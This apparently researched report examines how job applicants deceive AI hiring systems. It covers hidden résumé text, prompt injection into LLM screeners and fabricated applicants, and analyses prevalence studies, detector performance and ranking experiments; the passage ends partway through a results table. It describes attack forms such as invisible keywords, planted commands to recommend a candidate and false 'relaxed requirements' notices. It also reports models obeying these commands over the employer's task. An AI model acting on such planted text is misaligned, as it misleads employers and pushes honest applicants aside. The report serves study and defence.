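# Manipulated Résumés and Fabricated Applicants: How AI Hiring Systems Can Be Deceived

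## How automated hiring works and where it can be deceived

Automated hiring is the use of software to collect and sort job applications, question applicants and onboard new hires. Employers have searched stored résumés for keywords for decades. More recently, in large part because of the volume of applications, they have added large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can score a résumé against a job description or hold a spoken interview. Greenhouse, a company that sells recruiting software, found that 97% of applications never reach a conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The early, largely automated steps decide the outcome for most applicants, and some applicants try to deceive the software.

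People deceive hiring software in two ways. Some add text, usually invisible to a human reader, that changes how the software judges an application. Others invent the applicant, including the work history, the identity, and sometimes the face on the video call.

### One application, from upload to first day

An applicant for a data analyst job fills in a web form and attaches a résumé. Both go into the employer's applicant tracking system (ATS), the software that receives, stores, filters and ranks applications. Some employers also ask yes/no questions at this point, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a required qualification. A fixed rule removes anyone who gives the wrong answer. *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls these "kill questions".

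Next the system extracts the text. A PDF stores characters with instructions for drawing them on the page. A person sees the drawn page, while an extraction program collects the characters, and the two can differ. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard tools extract all machine-readable text, including text that a person viewing the page would not notice. Other systems also read the image of the page. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a system used at the Chinese company Alibaba that combines data stored in the PDF with text recognised from the page image, then restores the reading order, which multi-column résumés easily scramble.

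A parser then sorts the text into fields such as employers, dates, skills and education. Later steps may use only this record, without going back to the original file.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) groups the ways of matching a record to a job into three. The oldest is weighted keyword overlap. A common formula, TF–IDF, multiplies the number of times a word appears in a résumé by log(N/n), where N is the number of résumés and n is the number that contain the word. If 40 résumés in 1,000 mention Python and 900 mention teamwork, each "Python" weighs about thirty times as much as each "teamwork". The method is easy to inspect, but it handles different phrases with the same meaning poorly, and it cannot show whether the applicant has ever used Python. The second, newer method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have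 similar lists. In the third, an LLM reads and judges the résumé.

Most research on manipulation concerns this last kind of software, the résumé screener. Screeners can present their results in different forms. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six, including a yes/no recommendation, a numerical score, a requirement-by-requirement assessment and a ranking of several candidates. The form affects how easily a recruiter can catch an error. She can check a statement such as "meets the degree requirement" against the résumé, but she can't do the same with a bare score of 87.

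If the analyst scores well, her next step may be an interview with a bot. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, 2026) describes these bots as conversational systems that hold structured interviews by chat, voice or video. Some employers use software to score the transcript, so a model is again judging text that the applicant composed. A recruiter or manager then reviews the results and chooses who advances. Onboarding follows the job offer and involves identity documents, bank details, user accounts and a laptop. Part of this work may be done by an onboarding agent, an AI system that can carry out these tasks itself.

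The table sets out what each party has to go on at each step of a typical system. Products differ.

| Step | What the applicant controls | What the software accepts | What a person normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Every answer and the whole file | The answers to yes/no questions | Usually nothing yet |
| Text extraction | All text in the file, visible or not | Every character it finds | The drawn page, if anyone opens it |
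| Parsing | Headings, dates, wording | A skill listed under "skills" as a skill | A tidy profile |
| Keyword filter | Which terms appear, and how often | A term as evidence of the ability | The applications that passed |
| LLM score or ranking | All the text under judgment | Stated facts, and sometimes commands | A score, a label or a short summary |
| Interview bot | Answers, voice, camera picture | The speaker as the real applicant | A transcript and score, perhaps a recording |
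| Human decision | The impression left by earlier steps | Nothing new | A dashboard, with most attention on the top |
| Onboarding | Documents, bank details, delivery address | The hire as somebody the employer has already vetted | A list of completed tasks |

### How many employers use AI, and how often a person decides

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who runs the survey and who answers it. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers, and its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

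Surveys of hiring managers produce much higher numbers. Resume Genius, a résumé-writing service, surveyed 1,000 in the United States and found that nearly 80% use AI in hiring (CPA Practice Advisor, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). MyPerfectResume, a similar company, also surveyed 1,000 and found that 73% do (WICPA, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds*, 2026; O'Bannon, *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 2026). These numbers are probably higher partly because the question covers more than using AI to judge applicants. A manager who has a chatbot polish a job advertisement also uses AI in hiring.

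Figures for screening alone are lower and closer together. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* reports an August 2025 Resume.org poll of 1,399 American workers who knew their company's hiring practices. Of their companies, 57% used AI in hiring, and 79% of those used it to review résumés, or about 45% of the sample. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), a survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers by a company that sells interview software, puts AI use for résumé screening, candidate screening, candidate communication and assessments at between 34% and 43% each. These figures suggest that between a quarter and a half of employers use AI for screening. The share of applications that pass through AI is likely higher, since big employers use it more and receive more applications.

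AI interviewing appears to have grown quickly. HR Dive reports that in the Resume.org poll, 34% of the companies that used AI in hiring used it for interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview itself. That comes to about one company in ten. In November 2026, Greenhouse's poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries found that 52% already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year. The two samples differ too much to measure the growth exactly, and Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the result. However, candidates also report encountering these systems. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* draws on a survey of 2,950 candidates.

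Of the companies in the Resume.org poll that used AI, 39% used it somewhere in onboarding. The poll does not distinguish between chatbots that answer new hires' questions and agents that open accounts.

Surveys disagree about how often a human still decides whether an applicant advances. In the Resume Genius survey, 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said it screens out some candidates by rules that people set. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. Each survey had 1,000 respondents, so sampling error explains only a few points of the difference. Managers may count a rejection by a fixed rule as a human decision in one questionnaire and as an automatic one in the other.

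The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on information that over 30 employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026, so it cannot provide a national rate. Most of these employers regarded their tools as support for a human decision, but the regulator concluded that many were likely making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose dashboard marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red before rejecting them. The same chapter cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent staff said they automated rejections entirely. Under these practices, a person will read a manipulated application that scores highly, so the deception has to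 get past that person as well, but the honest candidate it pushes down the list may be rejected unread.

### Why a language model can take a résumé for an instruction

A résumé screener built on an LLM usually receives a single prompt containing the employer's instructions ("score this candidate against these requirements"), the job description and the text of the résumé. In a prompt injection, someone places text in this material to make the AI do what they want instead of its assigned task. The standard example is a hidden sentence in a résumé that tells the AI to recommend the candidate.

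An instruction planted in a résumé can work because an LLM does not separate instructions from the text it is judging. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older weakness in databases. Attackers once broke into many websites by typing database commands into form fields. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. An LLM instead takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to judge. Developers can train a model to prioritize the employer's part of the prompt, or put markers around the résumé. David C argues that these measures add a distinction the underlying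 technology lacks, so the problem may never go away completely.

He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. A screener fits the description well, since it influences who gets an interview, a decision in which the applicant has no say.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) states the weakness more formally. It divides the prompt into a region I, which holds the employer's trusted instructions, and a region D, which holds the candidate's content. An injection requires some of the candidate's text to end up inside I. A system that simply pastes the résumé after the instructions meets this condition for every applicant. Barach holds that good delimiters around D make the condition impossible to meet, whatever the résumé contains. But if David C is right, the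 delimiters are only more text in the prompt, and a model can fail to follow them.

Hiring is an unusual setting for this problem because, as Barach observes, the person under evaluation supplies the input to the evaluator. Most people who write web pages have no stake in how an AI assistant summarises them, whereas every applicant has a stake in the score and controls the whole document. But applicants face two constraints. A human may open the file, so planted text has to reach the software without a reader noticing it. Applicants also generally know little about the specific system. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that automated screening is common but cannot see the employer's prompt or test anything on the system.

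A screener cannot simply refuse every request to bend the rules. Roy and colleagues point out that an authorised HR administrator may waive a degree requirement, while the same request from an ordinary recruiter, or from inside a résumé, is an attack. The wording can be identical, so the system has to check where the request came from.

### Steering the evaluator and giving it false facts

Zhang and colleagues divide hidden résumé text into two types: instruction injection, which gives the AI a command, and data injection, which adds skills, experience or keywords. In their study of 196,682 real résumés, more than 90% of the cases of hidden text were data injection. They suggest one reason is that many screening systems parse résumés into fields and then match keywords, so they have a field for a planted skill but none for a planted command. Data injection is also older than LLM screening.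 The researchers found hidden skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019, when the likely target was an ordinary keyword search.

Instruction injection and false claims call for different remedies. A screener that followed only the employer's instructions would be immune to injection, but it would still accept a false claim of five years' experience in hospital billing, because the employer asked it to credit relevant experience. For this reason, Barach excludes visible false claims from his definition of injection and treats them as a problem of truthfulness.

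Data injection is concealed, like a hidden command, but it influences the score in the same way as an ordinary lie. Because the text is concealed, software can find it by comparing the page as displayed with the extracted text. Hidden keywords are not always false, since some applicants conceal skills they really have. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm's briefing for employers, also lists hidden copies of job descriptions, which make no claim about the applicant.

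Comparing a résumé's visible page with the text software extracts from it can't expose a lie that is written openly. That takes evidence from outside the application, such as a call to a former employer, an identity check or a piece of work done under observation. The extreme case is the fabricated applicant, whose identity, location or work history is invented, stolen or borrowed. Such an applicant may also use a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered video or audio that makes one person look or sound like another.

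### Who deceives, and what for

The ordinary job seeker wants an interview. Fortune (2025), reporting on a Greenhouse survey, notes that American applicants may see their use of AI as "leveling the playing field" against employers who use it to screen them. An ordinary job seeker applies under her real name and needs help only with the early steps. After that, she must answer questions about her experience herself, and the employer can still find anything she hid in her résumé.

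Members of a fraud ring apply for jobs under invented or stolen identities to collect wages. They gain little until the salary arrives, so they also have to get through the interview, the identity check and onboarding. Hidden text is of little use to them because people who invent an entire career can openly write whatever the job advertisement asks for.

A state programme may want money, access to the employer's systems, or both. The best-known example is North Korea's, which places remote IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. Onboarding is the most valuable step for those seeking access, because the new hire receives accounts and a laptop. AI agents add another risk at this stage. A prompt injection in a résumé leads to a wasted interview, but Mintz warns that where an assistant can open files and send email, a well-made injection may lead it to send out confidential data.

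Employers often cannot tell which of these people they are dealing with, and survey questions tend to group them together. In the Greenhouse survey, 65% of American hiring managers said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively. That figure includes reading answers from an AI-written script, hidden prompts and deepfakes, so it doesn't measure how common any one of them is.

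## How often real résumés contain hidden text

Counting hidden text requires the original résumé files, which few outside researchers see in bulk. The largest published count comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the recruiting software company hireEZ. They searched 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for text that someone appeared to have hidden to influence automated screening. Other published figures range from 0.01% to 41%, largely because they measure different things.

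### The résumés and the two detectors

The résumés came from two datasets, both with names and contact details removed. The Applicant Match dataset contains 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's candidate-matching product, about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. The ATS dataset contains 113,405 résumés from several companies' applicant tracking systems and goes back to July 2019, before employers used LLMs to screen applicants.

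Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, both using OpenAI's GPT-5. The cascade detector first applies fixed rules to the visual properties of each piece of text in the PDF, such as letter size and contrast with the background. About 2% of résumés contain text that fails these checks. GPT-5 then reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether each is an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a watermark left by a file converter.

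The comparison detector relies on GPT-5 instead of rules. It turns each page into an image and gives GPT-5 the images along with the text that extraction software collects from the same file. GPT-5 looks for text that a person reading the page would not see and judges whether it was hidden deliberately. This can catch tricks that no rule covers, but the model can miss passages in long documents and sometimes reports visible text as hidden.

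The cascade detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, compared with 25 seconds and 1.3 cents for the comparison detector. The researchers used only the cascade detector for the full count, which cost about $20 instead of $2,680, so every prevalence figure in the study depends on that detector's accuracy.

### How many flagged résumés were real cases

The researchers measured that accuracy on part of the Applicant Match dataset. The comparison detector failed on many files, mainly because it timed out on unusually long ones, and both detectors produced a result for only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés. The researchers grouped these résumés by which detector had flagged them and reviewed some from each group by hand. They counted a flagged résumé as a real case if the text was where the detector had reported it, a reader could hardly see it, and its content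 looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The cascade detector flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés. If the reviewed samples are typical of their groups, the number of real cases among them is:

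517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60 = 682.6

Dividing by 793 gives a precision (the share of flagged résumés that are real cases) of 86.1%. About one flag in seven was a false alarm, typically caused by decorative text in the same colour as its background, a leftover watermark or an oddly formatted header. The 60% comes from only 100 résumés, and its sampling error alone means the precision could be between about 83% and 89%.

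The cascade detector flagged 1.19% of the Applicant Match résumés (993 files) and 0.91% of the ATS résumés (1,037 files). These rates include false alarms, and removing one in seven flagged files lowers them to about 1.0% and 0.8%. The correction is less certain for the ATS dataset because the hand review covered only Applicant Match résumés, and the ATS files, which are older and come from other systems, may produce more or fewer false alarms.

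### How many cases the detectors missed

Zhang and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds because the detectors may have missed some hidden text. But they suggest that misses are rare, since they found no hidden text when they reviewed 100 of the résumés that neither detector had flagged.

A clean sample of 100 is weak evidence for this. If 2.95% of the 61,151 unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still be clean about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0295)^100 ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the sample therefore can't rule out about 1,800 missed résumés. The two detectors together found about 724 real cases (517 + 165.6 + 41). Another 1,800 would raise the rate in this group from about 1.2% to about 4%.

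Smaller miss rates could also easily go undetected. If 1% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, about 600 cases would have been missed, and a sample of 100 would still include none of them 37% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or about 60 résumés, the researchers would have had to read about 3,000 unflagged résumés and find no hidden text.

The overlap between the detectors is better evidence that they missed few cases. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals are caught both times, and the same method works here. The comparison detector found 558 real cases, of which the cascade detector had caught 517, or 93%. If the cascade detector caught 93% of all cases, the total would be about 737, and both detectors would have missed only 13.

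That estimate assumes the detectors fail independently, which is doubtful. Both rely on GPT-5 to judge what counts as deliberate, and both work from text that software can extract from the page, so they would probably both miss anything hidden elsewhere in the file. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found an applicant who had hidden more than 120 lines of code outside the page text. A rate of around 1% remains the best estimate for hireEZ's résumés, but the hand review does not rule out a rate several times higher.

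### What the hidden text contains

Data injection, which gives no command, made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the Applicant Match dataset and 95.7% in the ATS dataset. Lists of skills were the most common type of injected data. Other résumés contained hidden descriptions of work experience, requirements copied from a job advertisement, or degrees and certificates.

The remaining shares, 9.5% and 4.3%, come to about 94 and 45 résumés, so roughly 139 of the 196,682 résumés (0.07%) contained a hidden command. Accounts of the study often don't separate these commands from other hidden text. One of the researchers works at Duke University, whose news release *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions. That is about 14 times the actual share.

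About 60% of the commands combined several known techniques, and about 28% were simple requests to hire or recommend the applicant. All were in ordinary, readable language. Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised attacks, in which a program searches for a string of characters that pushes a particular model towards a chosen answer. Many of these attacks require access to the model or at least the chance to query it repeatedly, and applicants usually have neither. The cascade detector might also have missed such attacks, because machine-optimised text often looks like gibberish and the detector's second stage used GPT-5 to discard hidden text that looked accidental.

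Hidden text doesn't prove that the applicant meant to deceive anyone. Tianlong Chen, one of the study's researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained it. Max Leaming, who leads data science at ManpowerGroup, says in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that recruiters and services that send out résumés may add the text themselves, and that recruiters earn money when an application succeeds.

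Zhang and colleagues also compared groups of applicants and found mostly small differences. In the Applicant Match dataset, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. It was 1.29% in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because they were so numerous, but their rate was close to average. Media and design jobs had some of the highest rates, but these were based on very few cases. All these rates include false alarms, many of them caused by decorative elements and templates, so people with elaborately designed résumés could show a higher rate without hiding anything.

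### Why general-purpose detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors designed to find prompt injection in any kind of text. They ran them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which they had confirmed by hand to contain hidden text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks, PromptArmor uses an LLM to check whether a text contains an injection, and DataSentinel uses a model specially trained to be sensitive to injected commands.

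PromptArmor flagged 12 résumés, 7 of them correctly, and PromptGuard flagged 11, 5 of them correctly. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but only by flagging more than 90% of all the résumés, so fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

The test favoured hireEZ's two detectors, because both had already caught all 100 of the real cases. It was also a poor fit for the general-purpose detectors, PromptArmor and PromptGuard, which look for commands. A hidden list of programming languages contains none, and once software has extracted the text, the list is identical to a visible one. If the 100 cases had the same mix as the rest of the dataset, only nine or ten contained a command, and PromptArmor's seven correct flags would be a fairly good result.

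In *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026), researchers at the job site Indeed tested detectors on 168 real résumés that contained commands, mixed with 1,777 that did not. Two general-purpose detectors, Sentinel-v2 and ProtectAI-DeBERTa-v3, caught three and two of the 168, respectively. A third, Defender-Large, caught 67%, but nearly four out of five résumés it flagged contained no commands. Searching for 35 known phrases caught 37% with no false alarms.

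General-purpose detectors therefore do badly even on résumés that contain a planted command. Both research teams think this is partly because a single planted sentence has little effect on a detector's overall reading of several pages of ordinary career history. Augey and colleagues add that the shortest commands are ambiguous. A bare request to be hired could be an attempt to steer the AI or a sincere plea to a human reader, and even large models sometimes fail to flag it.

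### Whether the practice is growing

Zhang and colleagues' figures show a rise in hidden injections followed by a fall, although they write in their abstract that these injections have "increased noticeably over the past one to two years". In the ATS dataset, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The monthly rates in the Applicant Match dataset also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

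The fall in the ATS dataset is probably not due to chance. If its 13 half-year periods are of similar size, each contains about 8,700 résumés, and sampling error would rarely produce a drop from 1.2% to 0.67%. But a change in which companies supplied the résumés could also explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection drove the rise in 2024 and that applicants later grew more cautious as employers learned of the tactic. They did not test either explanation.

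Kingery reports that the number of flagged résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, even as the rate fell. If the rate fell by a third over that period, the number of résumés hireEZ handled grew about tenfold. This means more work for a company that has to check every file. But the increase in flagged résumés mostly reflects the growth in résumés passing through hireEZ's product, and it isn't evidence that applicants have become more likely to hide text.

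Later accounts mostly repeat the abstract's version. Barach describes the 1% as an increase over the preceding period, and Kingery writes that the trend is accelerating quickly. Neil Gong, a co-author of the study, told Kingery he was surprised by "how quickly the tactic is spreading".

Recruiters, companies and candidates also told the New York Times that hidden commands became much more common in 2025, as The Star reports. They may be right even though the overall rate of hidden text fell, because commands are a small part of the total and made up a larger share of cases in the more recent of hireEZ's two collections. Hidden keywords are much older. The trick of adding them in white text had been around for years when Fortune (2024) covered it, which fits the steady rate of 0.6% to 0.8% in résumés that predate ChatGPT.

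### Why other counts range from 0.01% to 41%

Several companies have published their own figures. Leaming told the New York Times that he estimated about 10% for ManpowerGroup, and Greenhouse gave the newspaper an estimate of 1%. hireEZ (2025) reported 3% to 5% from internal tests when it launched ResumeSense, a product that detects manipulated résumés. The 41% that Fortune reported comes from a survey of job seekers, published in Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025).

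| Source | What it counts | Among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augey and colleagues | Commands to the AI | A 5% sample of résumés uploaded daily to Indeed | At least 0.01% |
| Zhang and colleagues, commands only | Hidden commands | The ATS and Applicant Match datasets | 0.04% and 0.11% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all cases | Hidden commands, skills, experience and keywords | The same datasets | 0.91% and 1.19% |
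| Greenhouse, in The Star | Résumés containing "a trick" | Résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 | 1% |
| hireEZ | "Hidden or misleading content" | Résumés in internal tests | 3–5% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | Hidden text | Résumés it scans with AI, about a million a year | About 10% |
| Greenhouse | People who say they have used hidden text | 1,200 American job seekers | 41% |

Indeed's figure is a hundred times smaller than hireEZ's overall figure, in part because it covers only commands. It is between 4 and 11 times smaller than hireEZ's figures for commands. Part of that remaining gap may arise because Augey and colleagues give their figure as a lower bound. The applicants may also differ, since people upload résumés to a public job board for every kind of work. Together, the figures suggest that between one résumé in 10,000 and one in 1,000 contains a command.

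Greenhouse's 1% matches hireEZ's overall rate, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Hidden keywords make up most of hireEZ's total, and it is unclear whether Greenhouse counts them. Dodds describes the Greenhouse figure as covering "resume hacks", including AI prompts, and reports higher rates for jobs in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity.

The 3% to 5% from hireEZ's launch is harder to reconcile with the 1% that the study found in the same company's data. The wording explains some of the difference, because content can be misleading without being hidden. ResumeSense also flags "unusual match patterns", which could describe a résumé that openly repeats the job advertisement. The company had a commercial reason to publish a high number. Its chief executive, Steven Jiang, co-wrote the study, and Chen was its chief AI scientist while it collected the data. However, the study's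 rate is much lower than the one in the company's marketing, which makes it less likely that commercial interest inflated the study's result.

Leaming told Dodds that ManpowerGroup's 10% refers only to résumés scanned with a new system called Sophie, and that the share among all the company's résumés is probably a "single digit percentage". He was also counting hidden text of any kind, which could include accidents. But accidents alone can't explain the gap between ManpowerGroup's figure and hireEZ's, at least by hireEZ's standards, because the rules in hireEZ's cascade detector flag only about 2% of résumés even before GPT-5 removes the accidents. ManpowerGroup must be using looser rules or seeing different applicants. Without a hand-checked sample to support it, its figure deserves less weight than hireEZ's.

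The 41% is a share of people, while the other figures are shares of documents. Someone who tried hidden text once, years ago, is included in the 41% even if all their other applications were honest. But this explains only part of the difference. If 41% of job seekers used hidden text and only 1% of résumés contained it, those job seekers would have used it in about one of every 41 applications. People who try hidden text seem to use it more often than that. One graduate told the New York Times that she sent her altered résumé to roughly 30 employers.

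More likely, many respondents understood the question broadly. Greenhouse described prompt injections as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters, but some people may have said yes because they had added keywords openly or asked a chatbot to tailor their résumé to an advertisement. The sample may also include unusually heavy users of AI. The survey result is poor evidence of how many applications contain hidden text, since Greenhouse's own count in the same year put the share of résumés with it at 1%.

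In the same survey, 22% of American hiring managers said they had caught a prompt injection in a résumé. This can be consistent with very few applicants using hidden text, because each manager may receive many résumés. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who receives 25 has a 22% chance of getting at least one that does, and a manager who receives 100 has a 63% chance.

None of these counts measures how often hidden text helps an applicant. Zhang and colleagues had no record of who advanced or got an interview, and they chose not to test the text on live screening systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants. Gong told Kingery that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective", but the study contains no data on this. To find out whether hidden text changes a screener's decision, researchers have to give the screener the same résumé with and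 without the text.

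## Experiments on whether hidden text changes a screener's verdict

In the published experiments, planting a sentence or two in a résumé can move it from the middle of the ranking to the top with some models but has almost no effect with others.

These experiments give the text directly to the model, so they don't test whether hidden text survives extraction from the file. They also cover only LLM screeners, so their results may not apply to keyword filters.

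Barach reports that planted text manipulated an unprotected screener in every case he tried. His screener is a simulation that he programmed to obey any command reaching it, so the result is not evidence about real models.

### One altered résumé among ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten applicants for an IT support job. The models were GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

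The résumés were synthetic and followed one template. In the equal pools, all ten applicants had five years of relevant experience, the minimum in the job advertisement. In the mixed pools, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had the minimum, so even the weaker candidates were qualified. The researchers compared the rankings with and without planted text in one résumé across 100 rounds, shuffling the résumés each time.

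They tried a sentence of praise and a command to place the candidate above the rest, neither of which adds a qualification. The command is an instruction injection, while the praise fits neither of the types that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés.

The table gives the average number of places the candidate gained and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which she rose at all.

| Model and text | Equal pool | Stronger candidate, mixed pool | Weaker candidate, mixed pool |
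|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.16 (86%) | 1.46 (59%) | 3.04 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, command | 4.09 (85%) | 1.96 (79%) | 6.50 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.64 (7%) | 0.11 (14%) | −0.04 (7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, command | 2.36 (60%) | 1.03 (49%) | 2.64 (46%) |

In a pool of ten equally matched candidates, the average rank is 5.5, so a candidate can gain at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise alone raised the candidate an average of 4.16 places, to a rank of about 1.3. With GPT-4o-mini, the command raised her to about third, and praise had little effect.

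GPT-4o-mini's two figures for praise in the equal pool are hard to reconcile. The candidate reportedly rose in 7.4% of rounds and gained 0.64 places on average. Nobody can rise more than nine places, so rising in 7.4% of rounds would give her an average gain of at most 0.67. To reach 0.64, she would have had to jump from last to first in nearly every round in which she rose.

The mixed pools test whether planted text can outweigh real experience. If a model ranks the five stronger candidates first when there is no planted text, the weaker ones have an average rank of 8 and can gain at most seven places on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the command raised a weaker candidate by an average of 6.5 places, which would give her an average rank of 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice her experience. Baxi and colleagues write in their abstract that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger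 ones, which fairly describes GPT-4o-mini's response to praise but understates DeepSeek-V3.2's response to the command.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise was more likely to raise a candidate many places or not at all. A weaker candidate rose in only 41% of rounds, but her average gain over all rounds was 3.04 places, so she must have gained an average of at least 7.4 places in the rounds when she rose. A weaker candidate who starts last can gain only four places without overtaking a stronger one.

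The stronger candidates may have gained less only because they had less room to rise. If the model ranks by experience, their average rank is already 3, so they can gain only two places on average, and they gained 1.96 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the command. Baxi and colleagues also conclude that planted text is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for three of the four combinations of model and text, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the command, the average gain over both groups is 4.23 places, slightly more than in the equal pool.

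### When several applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues then added the same text to more of the résumés, running 30 rounds for each combination. In the equal pools, the advantage shrank as more résumés contained the text and vanished when all of them did. The researchers call this a collapse and attribute it to competition among the candidates with the added text.

Part of the collapse is arithmetic. The ranks in a pool of ten always add up to 55, so a candidate can rise only if others fall. When all ten inject hidden text, their average gain must be zero, whatever effect the text has on the model.

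The gain would shrink steadily even if the text never lost its power. Suppose that it always lifts the k injectors above everyone else and leaves their order among themselves unchanged. They then fill ranks 1 to k, with an average of (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is:

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

An injector moves up the ranking in this case only if at least one honest candidate ranked above her before. With m honest candidates, the chance of that is m/(m + 1).

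| Injectors in a pool of ten | Average gain per injector | Injectors who rise | Average loss per honest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 89% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 83% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 67% | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | – |

The share of injectors who rise should therefore fall much more slowly than the average gain. But Baxi and colleagues report that with DeepSeek-V3.2, this share approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés had the text, whereas it would be 67% from arithmetic alone. This suggests that the model also gave the text less weight when most résumés contained it.

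The average gain can also be zero whether or not the ranking is still any good. If everyone injects text and the model then ignores it, the most experienced candidates return to the top and the only loss is wasted effort. If the text instead outweighs the differences in experience, the order becomes arbitrary. An employer therefore needs to know whether better candidates still rank higher. Baxi and colleagues tested this only partly, because in their mixed pools only the stronger or only the weaker candidates injected text at any one time. Weaker candidates gained most when few of them used the command, and their gains shrank as more did. The researchers did not model shortlists, so it is unclear how many stronger candidates would have lost an interview.

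Employers are currently unlikely to see much of this competition. If about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as in hireEZ's data, and applicants act independently, fewer than 1 in 200 ten-person applicant pools would include two or more injectors. The results for a single injector are therefore more realistic, and they are also the results in which cheating helps the applicant most.

### Which kinds of text work best

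Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of text on more models in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings, paired them by similarity of meaning, and randomly chose 150 pairs for the experiment. A model read each candidate's profile separately and labeled the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match.

The attack success rate is the share of all candidates whose label rises by at least one level after the hidden text is added. Candidates who already have the top label can't rise, so they count as failed attacks. This lowers the highest possible rate for lenient models.

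The researchers tried four types of text:

- a one-sentence command to give a favourable label
- an invented job that fits the advertisement
- a repeated list of keywords taken from the advertisement
- false notices that the employer has relaxed the job's requirements

The researchers placed each type in four positions in the profile. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over those positions, with no defence in place. Some models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering, and the researchers ran three of these at two levels of reasoning.

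| Model | Command | Invented job | Keywords | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 32.5 | 46.2 | 22.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 23.3 | 32.8 | 14.3 | 67.7 |
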